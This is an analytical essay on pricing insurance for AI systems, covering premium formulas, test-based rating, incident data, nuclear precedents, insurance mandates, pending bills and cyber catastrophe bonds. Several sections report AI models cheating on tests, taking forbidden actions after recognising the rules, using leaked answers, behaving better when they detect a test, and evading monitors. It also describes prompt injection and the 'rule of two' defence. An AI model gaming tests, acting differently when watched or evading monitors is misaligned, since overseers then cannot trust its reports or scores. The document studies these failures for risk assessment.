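The table applies it to an invented example, a bank's customer service agent that handles 2 million conversations a year.

| Term | Where the figure comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
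| Severity | Past incidents, similar human errors, adversarial testing | $40,000 per claim |
| Probability | Tests under realistic conditions | 1 claim per million conversations |
| Exposure | Metered use of the system | 2 million conversations |
| System specification | The agent's autonomy, supervision and safeguards | 0.9 |
| Sector | The cost of errors in that line of business | 1.5 |
| Accumulation loading | Models of shared losses | 1.2 |
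| Profit margin | The insurer's target | 10% |

The first three terms give an expected loss of $80,000 a year. The next three raise this to $129,600, and the profit margin brings the premium to $144,000. The formula leaves out the insurer's expenses. If those took another 26% of the premium, as they did in American cyber insurance in 2021, the premium would be $202,500.

Insurers can estimate the severity of many AI errors from similar human errors. A chatbot that copies protected text or gives bad financial advice creates much the same legal exposure as an employee who does so. For the worst cases, Trout and colleagues rely on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They argue that this puts an upper bound on severity by finding the most sensitive data an agent will leak or the most damaging instruction it will follow. But the worst failure testers find is only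 a lower bound, because a more skilled or patient attacker may cause a worse one.

Limits on what an agent can do provide a firmer bound on losses. If the bank's software prevents the agent from moving more than $5,000 a day, no prompt can make it transfer $5 million that day. Trout and colleagues describe a similar precaution called the "rule of two", which lets an agent do at most two of three things: process untrusted material, read private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email then can't use the same agent to find confidential data and send it out.

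The probability in the example comes partly from a test. Testers run 20,000 realistic conversations and find ten harmful errors, or one per 2,000 conversations. The insurer also has to know what fraction of errors lead to claims, since most customers never notice a mistake or don't pursue it. The example assumes one in 500. If the true figure is one in 50, the premium should be ten times higher, and the insurer can learn this only from claims data, however much it tests the agent.

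Trout and colleagues want to measure exposure by use, such as the number of requests a company sends to its AI provider, instead of by revenue. Car insurers do something similar when they charge by the mile. A company that occasionally summarizes documents would no longer pay the same as one of equal size that runs thousands of agents. But providers usually meter use in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a reasoning model can use many times more of them on the same task for a small gain in quality. If the bank switched to such a model, its premium could rise tenfold if it were based on tokens, even though the bank's agent served no more customers.

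The system specification term adjusts for safeguards and other features, such as whether a person approves the agent's actions. Trout and colleagues want insurers to price the difference between prompt injection defenses that guarantee that text the agent reads can't change which actions it takes and those that only try to recognize suspicious text. An insurer could easily count the same safeguard twice. If a filter halves the error rate in tests, the probability term already includes its benefit, so a further 25% discount for the filter would make the premium too low. An insurer could make the same mistake with the sector term if it has already used banking claims to estimate severity.

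The formula also multiplies the expected loss by the accumulation loading, but the capital charge for a shared event is closer to a fixed addition. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, half of each company's risk came from a shared event, and the premium was about $59,000 on an expected loss of $10,000. If a company halved its separate risk, its premium should fall to $56,500, but an insurer that treated the loading as a multiplier of 5.9 would charge only about $44,000. The formula therefore overstates how much a careful company should save when most of the premium pays for shared losses.

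### Test scores as rating factors

A test has to give clearly different results for different systems to serve as a rating factor. Suppose a test found that one AI model cheated by breaking the rules of a task in 1% of its runs, a second in 4% and a third in 60%. If those rates predicted claims, they would justify much larger price differences than the 25% security discount that some cyber insurers offered.

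With 25 scenarios, small differences in score may mean little. If each scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for a gap between 1% and 4%, but not for the gap between 4% and 60%.

It is less clear whose premium the score should affect. A developer may offer several models with different scores, so its insurer would have to decide how much weight to give each one. For companies that use AI, the score describes the supplier, so thousands of customers of the same model would get the same rating, however well each had set up its own agents. As with discounts for security products, a discount for using the model with the best score could also push all these companies toward one supplier.

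Some tests measure something closer to an insurable loss. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar age and ability. The results varied greatly, apparently because the developers had installed different safeguards. An insurer covering copyright claims could reasonably charge more for a model that reproduces whole chapters, but it would still have to estimate how often publishers sue and how much they win.

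Cheating can also lead to a real loss. OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A tendency to cheat therefore plausibly matters to a liability insurer, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how much more a model that cheats twice as often will cost the insurer.

### Why a good score may not mean fewer claims

No published study has compared AI systems' test scores with their owners' later insurance claims. If 1% of companies whose systems scored well made a claim each year, and 2% of companies whose systems scored poorly did, researchers would have to follow about 2,300 companies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There are too few frontier developers for a study of that size, just as there are too few for trials of security products. If researchers studied companies that use AI instead,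 most of those companies would have replaced the models that were tested by the time the study ended.

Test scores may overstate how reliable an agent is. NIST, the American standards agency, reviewed records of past tests and found that some agents had passed by obtaining information the testers never meant them to have. If an agent passes 95 of 100 tasks, but three of those passes depended on leaked answers, its real failure rate is 8% instead of 5%. An insurer that trusted the score would underestimate expected failures by more than a third.

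Cheating is also hard to count. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, used an AI monitor to read the reasoning and actions of models taking its cybersecurity tests. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly banned. None of the prompts specifically told the models to cheat. The institute treats its figures as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches 80% of a clumsy model's cheating but only 20% of a subtle one's, a clumsy model that cheats in 10% of runs will score 8%, while a subtle model that cheats in 20% will score 4%. The insurer would then give the discount to the customer whose model cheats more.

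According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. An insurer therefore can't rely on a test of whether a model recognizes the rules. The institute also warns that the harm from cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. In the pricing formula, severity would rise while probability stayed the same, so a rating based only on the cheating rate would miss the change.

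A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognizes 70% of its test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails in 10% of the others. It will fail 3% of its test runs overall, but 10% of its runs with real customers, where it sees no sign of a test. An insurer that set its premium from the test result would collect less than a third of what it needed. More realistic tests would help, and so would records from ordinary use. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could tell insurers how often an agent takes high-impact actions, how often the provider's filters block it, and whether people review its decisions when they are supposed to. Customers would have to let their provider share information about their business.

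Those records could also show when a system changes. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. Even quarterly tests can miss a short-lived fault, such as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew after about a week. An insurer could require a new test whenever the customer changes models, but it would also need the right to change the price or terms during the policy. Otherwise, if a test showed that the price was wrong, the insurer would have to wait until renewal to correct it.

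Routine tests are least useful for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. If the bank's agent completed 20,000 test conversations without a serious failure, we could be 95% confident only that its failure rate was below about one in 6,700. At 2 million conversations a year, it could still fail seriously up to about 300 times a year. To show with the same confidence that the agent would cause a disaster less than once a century, testers would need 600 million clean runs. Those runs would also have to include the unusual conditions that could cause the disaster, which the testers may not have thought of. Red teaming can find a dangerous ability much faster than random testing, but it doesn't measure how often anyone will use that ability to do harm.

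### Incidents per unit of AI use

Public records of AI incidents are another possible way to check whether systems are becoming safer when there is no claims data. Trout and colleagues report an estimate by AIUC that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. AIUC's index of incidents, which combines a public incident database, lawsuits, and reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, rose to 3.8 times its 2023 level. Its index of use, based on user numbers, messages, tokens and business spending, rose to 19 times its 2023 level.

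The direction of the result is fairly robust. AIUC recalculated the ratio without each of its data sources in turn, then without various pairs, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception omitted both the incident database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own reports, which had little data for 2023.

But these checks can't correct a bias that most of the sources share. Journalists and volunteers can document only so many incidents, and they may lose interest in common ones, so reported incidents will probably grow more slowly than use even if AI is no safer. Trout and colleagues suspect that such underreporting is substantial. The company reports have a different problem, because their counts of banned accounts and blocked material depend partly on how hard a company looks for misuse. In the one comparison that takes both figures from a single company, OpenAI's moderation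 actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%.

The estimate also leaves out the cost of each incident. Trout and colleagues contrast an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with recent lawsuits over deaths, which could each settle for millions of dollars. If the average cost of an incident rose fivefold while incidents per unit of use fell by 80%, the expected loss per unit of use would not change.

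For insurers, the figures are mainly a warning about charging by use. If claims had followed the incident index, an insurer that kept its 2023 price per unit of use would have been charging about five times too much by 2025. If they had followed OpenAI's moderation figures, it would have needed to cut that price only slightly after 2024. An insurer can't tell from AIUC's index which of these to expect, and Trout and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from three yearly figures.

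### What nuclear premiums implied about accidents

Nuclear power offers a better precedent for pricing a catastrophe with almost no losses to learn from. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from American premiums that insurers were allowing for a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). An official 1975 study had estimated that a reactor core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years. Trout adds that a 1992 study based on actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

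The inference would mean little if the 1981 study had treated the whole premium as expected loss, since any loading would make accidents look more likely than insurers believed. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, did remove the insurers' expenses. They were designing a fund to pay for dismantling damaged reactors, and they needed a probability to set its price. For property insurance from the main commercial pool, they used:

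*probability = premium × (1 − expense share) × share of losses from maximum claims ÷ policy limit*

The premiums ran from $1 million to $1.75 million a year for $300 million of cover. Chernick and colleagues deducted 30% for expenses and assumed that claims for the full limit made up 75% of expected losses. The highest premium then gives:

*$1.75 million × 0.70 × 0.75 ÷ $300 million ≈ 1 in 327*

The lowest gives 1 in 571. Adjusting for interest earned on premiums and for rising policy limits widened the range slightly, to between 1 in 307 and 1 in 622. Liability premiums gave similar results. The premiums of two insurers owned by the electricity companies were much less informative, with one range from 1 in 277 to 1 in 2,173. Those insurers could demand more money from their members after an accident, so the ordinary premium might cover only part of the expected cost.

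Chernick and colleagues deducted nothing for the capital at risk. They argued that a total loss would have cost the American insurers only about 4% of a year's profits, after foreign reinsurers paid their half. This is a reasonable argument for a small capital charge, though they admitted that they could not measure the charge. If half of the premium left after expenses had paid for capital, the implied frequency would have been 1 in 800. The charge would have had to take 98% of that premium to bring the frequency down to 1 in 20,000. A missing capital charge could account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

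A more serious problem is that insurers set the premiums for 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That was the only accident of its kind in 517 reactor-years at American light-water reactors, the standard commercial type. An insurer could have reached a figure close to 1 in 400 from that count alone. The 1981 premiums therefore don't show that insurers foresaw the risk before they had a loss.

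Premiums from before the accident are a fairer test. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) describes a calculation that Herbert Denenberg, a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, presented at a 1973 licensing hearing for Three Mile Island. Liability insurers charged $1,000 per $1 million of cover in the highest layers they sold. After deducting 42% for expenses, Denenberg inferred a rate of about one serious accident per 1,700 reactor-years.

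Wood applied the same method to a smaller accident. The liability claims from Three Mile Island had settled for about $25 million. For an accident of that cost, the 1973 price of cover implied a frequency of 1 in 1,060 reactor-years, and the official study implied 1 in 33,000. One had occurred in about 500 reactor-years, so the insurers had underestimated the frequency by a factor of two and the official study by a factor of 66. The 1973 price is better evidence of foresight than the 1981 premiums, but it also shows that the insurers were less cautious than Trout's comparison suggests.

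Denenberg's figure of 1 in 1,700 is weaker evidence than Wood's, because the general manager of the insurance pools had said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. Insurers would have charged that minimum even if they had believed the official study. The lower layer that Wood used cost $1,625 per $1 million, so the amount above the minimum could reflect a judgment about risk.

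All these comparisons depend on one accident. Other reactor-related liability claims had cost the commercial pool less than $350,000 in total. With one accident in 517 reactor-years, the usual 95% range for the true frequency runs from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000, so the official estimate was at the very edge of that range. The observed frequency also depends on which reactors are included. Chernick and colleagues got 1 in 416 for larger reactors alone, and 1 in 270 when they added experimental designs and an accident at one of them.

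The two estimates also described different events, which may explain some of the fiftyfold gap. The official figure was for a melted core, while the 1981 figure was for an accident expensive enough to exhaust a property policy, which could happen without a meltdown. The official study assumed that major property damage was much more common than the accidents it counted.

The early rate did not last either. The United States has had roughly 100 working reactors for most years since 1981, so a rate of 1 in 400 would have meant a serious accident about every four years. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. Trout and colleagues give part of the credit to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the electricity companies founded after the accident to inspect one another's plants and share incident reports. The insurers' estimate may have been right for the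 reactors of the 1970s but far too high a decade or two later. AI systems could change as much within a few policy years.

Insurers also never had to price the largest nuclear accidents, so their premiums provide no direct evidence about accidents that would have cost billions. According to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, private insurers had $140 million of liability cover available at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Chernick and colleagues report that by 1981 the insurers had paid about $28 million for the accident and reserved another $50 million, together little more than half of that cover. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) traces how the government, insurers and power companies have divided the catastrophic risk since the 1950s.

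### Engineering inspections as a substitute for claims

Nuclear premiums differed mostly because of what an accident would cost. In 1981 liability premiums ran from $273,000 to $750,000 per reactor, a range Chernick and colleagues attribute mainly to the reactor's size, the number of people living nearby and the value of their property. None of these factors measures how carefully the operator runs the plant.

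Insurers use inspections as a substitute for loss history. American Nuclear Insurers, the commercial pool, sends engineers to each site and uses their findings to set an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. Trout and colleagues report that such findings have changed nuclear premiums by up to about 40%. Insurers' engineers also assess new designs that have little or no operating history. The broker WTW interviewed the pool's director of specialty risk engineering in *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), and the host said this kind of review helps determine whether a project goes ahead.

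With so few large claims, nobody can check directly whether plants with worse ratings have more accidents. Trout instead cites evidence that the ratings agree with the regulator's reports and with a usually private safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. If separate groups of inspectors rank the plants similarly, they are probably measuring something real. But they could all overlook the same danger, and agreement about the ranking does not show how large the surcharge should be.

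AI insurers could use the same kind of check now. They could ask several independent groups to test the same systems, using different scenarios, and see whether the rankings agree. They could repeat the comparison after each major update to find out how long a ranking lasts. Unlike nuclear inspectors, who can't melt down a reactor as a test, AI testers can make a copy of an agent fail thousands of times in a simulated company, at little cost and without harming anyone.

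## What a legal duty to insure would change

Companies can mostly choose whether to buy cyber insurance. Large business customers often expect their suppliers to carry it, but a company that dislikes the price can usually go without. A law requiring AI developers to insure would remove that option and fix one problem in the cyber market. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies that each paid $167,000, the safer half expected to lose only $50,000 a year and had good reason to drop their cover. If the law made them keep it, the average risk would not rise through their departure, and total premiums would reflect the risk of the whole industry.

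A second benefit, according to Trout, is that insurers would have less reason to fear losing customers by making them safer. A customer that becomes much safer may think it no longer needs cover, but a legal duty would require it to keep buying. It could still use its improved record to get a cheaper policy from a competitor.

A legal duty to insure would produce more policyholders and so more claims data, which would help insurers price frequent losses but not a catastrophe that has never happened. The guaranteed market may attract some capital from investors, but insurers could still decline to offer cover.

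A mandate could also worsen the problem Schwarcz and Wolff describe, in which competition discourages insurers from assessing risk carefully. A company that buys insurance by choice wants the policy to pay after a loss, but one that buys it to comply with the law may only want the cheapest proof of cover, especially if the policy would mainly compensate strangers whom the company could never have paid itself. Such a company has little reason to object to broad exclusions or a weak insurer, and good reason to prefer an insurer that asks few questions.

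Car insurance, which nearly every American state requires, shows that compulsory insurance can lead insurers to work on reducing harm. Weil notes that car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, because insurers pay for the injuries. But car insurers also see enough crashes to learn quickly when they have misjudged a car, whereas AI catastrophes would be too rare to give insurers that feedback.

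### Two ways to write the law

Trout compares two designs for an AI mandate. He thinks the first would achieve little and recommends the second.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes only |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
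| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for infrastructure failure, weapons of mass destruction or systemic failures of AI agents |
| Who may sell the cover | Any insurer, including the developer's own | Only highly rated insurers, and not the developer's own |

Under the broad design, Trout expects several large insurers to compete for the business. Some would charge too little, to win customers and collect loss data before their rivals. Most would make only a modest effort to estimate the risk and would learn the rest from claims. The premiums would probably resemble cyber premiums. With many policyholders and frequent small claims, an outsider could compare total premiums with losses after a few years, which would give fairly good information about the market as a whole. Differences in premiums between insured companies would mostly reflect their revenue and industry, at least at first.

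These premiums would contain very little information about catastrophic risk. Insurers would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Suppose the law forbids this, and a developer expects $3 million a year in ordinary claims and has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that uses up the $100 million limit. The catastrophe adds $100,000 to expected yearly claims, for a pure premium of $3.1 million. If its probability doubled, the pure premium would rise by only about 3%, so the insurer would have little reason to hire specialists to estimate that probability. One industry insider told Trout that insurers might at best form a working group, and at worst give the job to someone who was already busy.

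The largest developers might not take part in this market. Companies such as Google and Microsoft could satisfy the law through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Whether a developer pays its captive $10 million or $100 million, the money stays within the same group, so the price shows little more than what the developer chose to charge itself. If the captive bought reinsurance, it would have to pay a price set by an outsider, which would be more informative, but the broad design wouldn't require it to buy any.

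The premium in the narrow design would reflect only catastrophes, not claims over wrong answers or copyright. With a $2 billion limit, the same 1 in 1,000 chance gives a pure premium of $2 million, and if the chance doubles, so does the pure premium. Because an insurer with this much at stake can't wait for claims, Trout expects it to model how a catastrophe could come about. He suggests that the law could also require it to search systematically for new threats. The narrow design should therefore produce better information about individual firms and about how likely a catastrophe is, but it would be much less informative about how large the catastrophe could be.

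### What insurers would charge, and where cover runs out

Typical cyber policies cost 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit each year. Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of AI catastrophe cover would cost 6% to 10% of the limit, which is 12 to 200 times the cyber rate. He expects insurers to stop offering cover much above $500 million. The $2 billion limit he recommends is four times that, so the narrow mandate would require a policy that the market would probably not supply.

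His solution is for developers to form a mutual, or for the government to force insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool whose members share the risk. Either way, a single insurer would probably cover every frontier developer.

A single pool could make cover much cheaper. In the earlier example of developers with independent 1% yearly chances of a $1 billion claim, each premium was about $29 million if one insurer covered five of them and $109 million if it covered only one. With a $2 billion limit, these figures double to about $58 million (3% of the limit) and $218 million (11%). The developer is equally dangerous in both cases, but a regulator who compared the premiums without knowing how many developers each insurer covered might think its risk had fallen by almost three quarters.

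A monopoly could also make premiums less informative about each developer's risk, because an insurer has less reason to charge safer developers less when they can't leave for a cheaper competitor. Trout points out that the American nuclear pool has a monopoly on some compulsory cover and still adjusts its premiums for each plant. He also cites evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses, because competitors can't take the benefit. This evidence is encouraging about safety, but weaker on whether a monopoly's prices would show which developer was riskier. And if the government had forced the insurers to take part, the premium would not show that anyone was willing to accept the risk at that price.

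### What a policy limit hides

An insurer's expected payment stops rising once the harm exceeds the policy limit. The table shows this for a developer with a $2 billion limit and a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Harm if the catastrophe happens | Expected harm per year | Pure premium |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $20 million |
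| $2 trillion | $20 billion | $20 million |

A developer that reduced the potential harm from $2 trillion to $20 billion would prevent $19.8 billion in expected harm a year but save nothing on its premium. If it instead reduced the chance of the $2 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%, it would save $2 million on its premium, even though it would prevent only $2 billion in expected harm a year.

This matters most for measures that contain a disaster after it has begun, such as the ability to shut a model down quickly. Large developers have another reason to take these measures, because they remain liable for harm above the limit. In the example, a company with $300 billion in net assets that cut the harm to $20 billion would reduce its own expected loss by about $2.8 billion a year. A company with $10 billion would go bankrupt in either case, so it would save nothing.

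Trout thinks a high enough limit would largely solve the problem, because beyond some point, greater potential damage would hardly make developers and insurers more careful. This argument is plausible for precautions that prevent an accident, since they may be the same whether the accident would cost $2 billion or $2 trillion. It is less convincing for measures that only reduce harm above the limit.

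### When the insurer can't pay either

An insurer can be judgment-proof even though its policies have limits, because one cause can produce several claims at once. Suppose an insurer with $3 billion in capital covers five developers for $2 billion each, and a shared flaw has a 0.5% yearly chance of causing full claims against all five. The insurer would then owe $10 billion but could pay only $3 billion, so victims would receive 30 cents on the dollar. Its expected loss is $15 million a year, compared with $50 million in expected claims, so it could charge $35 million a year less than an insurer able to pay in full.

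Trout would guard against this by accepting only insurers with a high financial strength rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best. That should exclude insurers with too little capital for the risks the agency recognizes. But the agency would have to estimate the same shared risk with just as little data. Insurers also generally pay for their own ratings, an arrangement Weil criticizes in safety auditors.

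For the most extreme harms, Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and would hold insurers liable for false ones. An assessment can include information that a premium doesn't, such as the likelihood of harm above the policy's limit and which dangers the insurer couldn't evaluate. Even if nobody could verify the estimate, a regulator could see whether the insurer had ignored a failed safety test.

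Liability for false assessments would be harder to enforce. Suppose an insurer puts the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at 1 in 100,000, and the disaster happens. A court would struggle to tell whether the estimate was wrong or everyone was very unlucky. The claims would probably have bankrupted the insurer already, so the threat of further damages would not have made it more careful. If courts punished only estimates that were too low, insurers would also have a reason to publish high ones. High estimates would cost them little, because harm above the limit doesn't affect the premium. Liability would work better for facts that a court can check before any disaster, such as whether the published assessment matches the one the insurer uses internally.

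Weil considers such disclosure normal because insurers already file their rates and policy forms with state regulators. But these filings can contain little evidence, as the cyber filings did. Trout expects AI cover to come mainly from the less regulated part of the market, where insurers don't have to file their prices, so Congress or the states would have to create a new duty to disclose. That duty could make developers less open with their insurers, just as the fear of lawsuits has made companies less open in investigations of data breaches.

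### Too few developers to check the price

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the FRONTIER Act, estimates that about five companies would fall in the bill's top tier. If a narrow mandate covered five developers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, we should expect one catastrophe about every 20 years. But 20 years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3% a year per developer. That record would fit a rate of 1% or 0.1%, and so a pure premium of $20 million or $2 million. American nuclear insurers had 517 reactor-years of experience by 1981, and five AI developers would need more than a century to accumulate as many developer-years.

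Checking the differences between developers would be harder still. If the safer developers had a 0.5% yearly risk and the others had 1%, researchers would need about 4,700 developer-years from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five developers, collecting that much data would take nearly 2,000 years. A regulator could instead check whether developers with higher premiums had more small incidents, but this would help only if small incidents predicted catastrophes.

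An insurer with so few customers may also find it hard to stay independent of them. If it covers all five developers and one leaves, it could lose a fifth of its business. Developers would then have some of the power over insurers that Weil fears they would have over auditors.

A monopoly insurer wouldn't have to worry about losing customers, but it might prefer low safety standards. Under negligence law, courts often judge a company against common practice in its industry. Trout notes that an insurer covering the whole industry can limit its claims by keeping the standard for common practice low, and may oppose efforts to raise it. Strict liability removes this motive, because the developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

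Insurers might also lobby for laws that limit developers' liability. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced them. He adds that courts tend to award higher damages against defendants with insurance. If so, a mandate could raise premiums even if the danger stayed the same.

### Refusal of cover as a ban

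If the law forbids a developer to operate without insurance, insurers can effectively ban it by refusing cover, even though no legislature has voted for a ban. Weil is comfortable with a version of this, and says the system is working if a developer has to slow down or change direction because it can't afford the premium.

He is right if the premium is high because the expected harm is high. But in the earlier example, the same developer would pay $58 million in a pool and $218 million to an insurer with no other business, and the $160 million difference is entirely the cost of capital. If the work were worth $100 million a year to the developer after all other costs, it would continue at the first price and stop at the second. A premium can also fail to stop a project that should not go ahead. With a 1% yearly chance of $2 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $20 billion a year, but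 any developer that could afford the $218 million premium could continue.

Insurers may also withdraw from the whole market at once. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they excluded terrorism or sharply raised their prices, and the premium per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. An accident at one AI developer could have a similar effect on the others, even if they had done nothing wrong.

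Trout says that halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory". He warns that if the law allowed captives, the largest companies would insure themselves while smaller ones might find no cover. A mandate therefore needs a rule for cases where nobody will sell the required policy. The rule could, for example, lower the required coverage limit or have the government provide the cover. In either case, officials would have to make some of the judgments about acceptable risk that the mandate was supposed to leave to insurers.

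### What current bills require

American lawmakers have so far concentrated on auditing and liability. The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places its strictest duties on developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Licensed private verifiers would have to assess these developers. The sponsors' summary, reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, lists risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements, but not insurance. Weil says that linking verification to insurance would require an amendment.

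The bill would require verifiers to assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering both the probability and the size of the harm. An insurer with a $2 billion limit, however, has no financial reason to consider harm above that amount. If Congress replaced the verifiers with insurers, it would lose the assessment of harm above the limit unless it also adopted Weil's disclosure rule.

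Under the bill, verifiers could lose their licenses if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

The bill counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, twice the $500 million at which Trout expects insurers to stop offering cover. If a developer were liable for all of the damage, any such event would exhaust a policy of that size. The premium would then reflect the likelihood of these events but not their size.

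*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress in early December: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but the comparison does not mention a duty to insure. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Another Trahan bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). If these liability measures became law, developers with enough assets to lose would have more reason to buy insurance voluntarily.

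Some state proposals would have the opposite effect. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by an accredited private organization. That would have reduced insurers' expected claims, and therefore premiums, whether or not the standards made AI safer.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that the institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published in July. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for any catastrophe their models caused. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, or as significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The summary lists no insurance requirement and describes the potential harm as more than any insurer could absorb.

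Strict liability would bring premiums closer to the expected harm, because victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer had been careless. But without compulsory insurance, it wouldn't solve the judgment-proof problem, because a stricter law doesn't increase what a bankrupt developer can pay.

Two of the model bill's provisions would also make premiums harder to interpret. If several developers had contributed to a model, victims could recover the full amount from any one of them, so a developer's premium would partly reflect the carelessness and finances of the others. A developer that let anyone download a model would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years afterward. Most policies last one year, so the developer might have to renew its cover several times for a model it could no longer recall.

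Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises another objection to wider strict liability. Liability insurers would pay for many injuries that victims' own health insurance already covers, and consumers would bear the extra cost through higher prices. Developers' premiums would also rise even if their systems were no more dangerous. This objection is weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, which should cause far fewer of the injuries that health insurers pay for.

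## Other ways to put a price on the extreme tail

Even under the narrow mandate that Trout recommends, a developer's premium would not reflect harm above $2 billion. Investors, other developers or the government could cover some losses above that. Similar arrangements already exist for cyberattacks, nuclear accidents and terrorism, but they differ greatly in how much we can learn about the risk from their terms.

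### How a cyber catastrophe bond works

A catastrophe bond pays an insurer after a disaster with money that investors have already handed over. The insurer sets up a separate company, which sells notes to investors and keeps the proceeds in safe assets as collateral. Each year the investors receive a coupon, which is the interest on those assets plus a fixed percentage, called the spread, that the insurer pays for protection. If a disaster meets the bond's conditions, known as the trigger, the insurer takes some or all of the collateral. If none does before the bond matures, the investors get their money back.

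In December 2025 the insurer Beazley sold $300 million of these notes. According to Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025), the notes protect Beazley until the end of 2028 against any single cyber event that costs it more than $500 million. The modeling company RMS estimated the risk. Payouts depend on Beazley's own losses, and the notes cover a share of the losses in each range below.

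| Class | Size | Range of Beazley's loss | Modeled expected loss per year | Spread | Spread ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 million | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| B | $100 million | $600 million to $1 billion | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| C | $60 million | $500 million to $600 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

An event that cost Beazley $1.2 billion would wipe out Classes B and C and half of Class A, so investors would lose $230 million. By the model's estimates, their losses would average about $3.7 million a year. Beazley pays them $25.1 million a year, nearly seven times as much.

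Part of the difference compensates investors for putting up the full $300 million as collateral. A reinsurer that promised the same amount could use much of its capital to back hurricane and fire policies too. Investors may also distrust the model, or want extra pay for studying an unfamiliar risk. The Geneva Association (2024) says the complexity of cyber risk and the variety of policy wordings make it harder to attract more investors.

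The price does not show how much each of these reasons contributes. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports AM Best's finding that bonds covering property risks paid an average of 2.97 times their expected loss in 2025. If investors wanted only that multiple from Class A, its 7% spread would imply an expected loss of about 2.4%, nearly three times the modeled figure. Investors may think the modeled figure is far too low, or they may accept it and charge more for cyber risk anyway.

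The spreads also vary less than the risk. Class C has 2.5 times the expected loss of Class A but pays only 1.5 times the spread. A straight line through those two prices gives a spread of about 4.7% for a bond with no expected loss. Investors apparently want a minimum return for tying up their money, much as the nuclear insurance pools refused to sell cover below a fixed price in 1973. This minimum makes up a larger share of the price for rarer disasters, so bond prices are least informative about the most extreme losses.

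Spreads can also fall when the modeled risk doesn't. Beazley planned to raise $200 million and first offered Class C investors at least 10.75%. It ended up selling more notes at a lower spread, with the same modeled expected loss. Its two bonds from 2024 paid 10.5 to 11.3 times their expected loss, while the new one pays 5.1 to 8.5 times. AM Best suggests that investors may now accept less because Beazley and another issuer, Chubb, have been open about their customers, models and prices. That supports Weil's argument that insurers would charge less to developers that reveal more.

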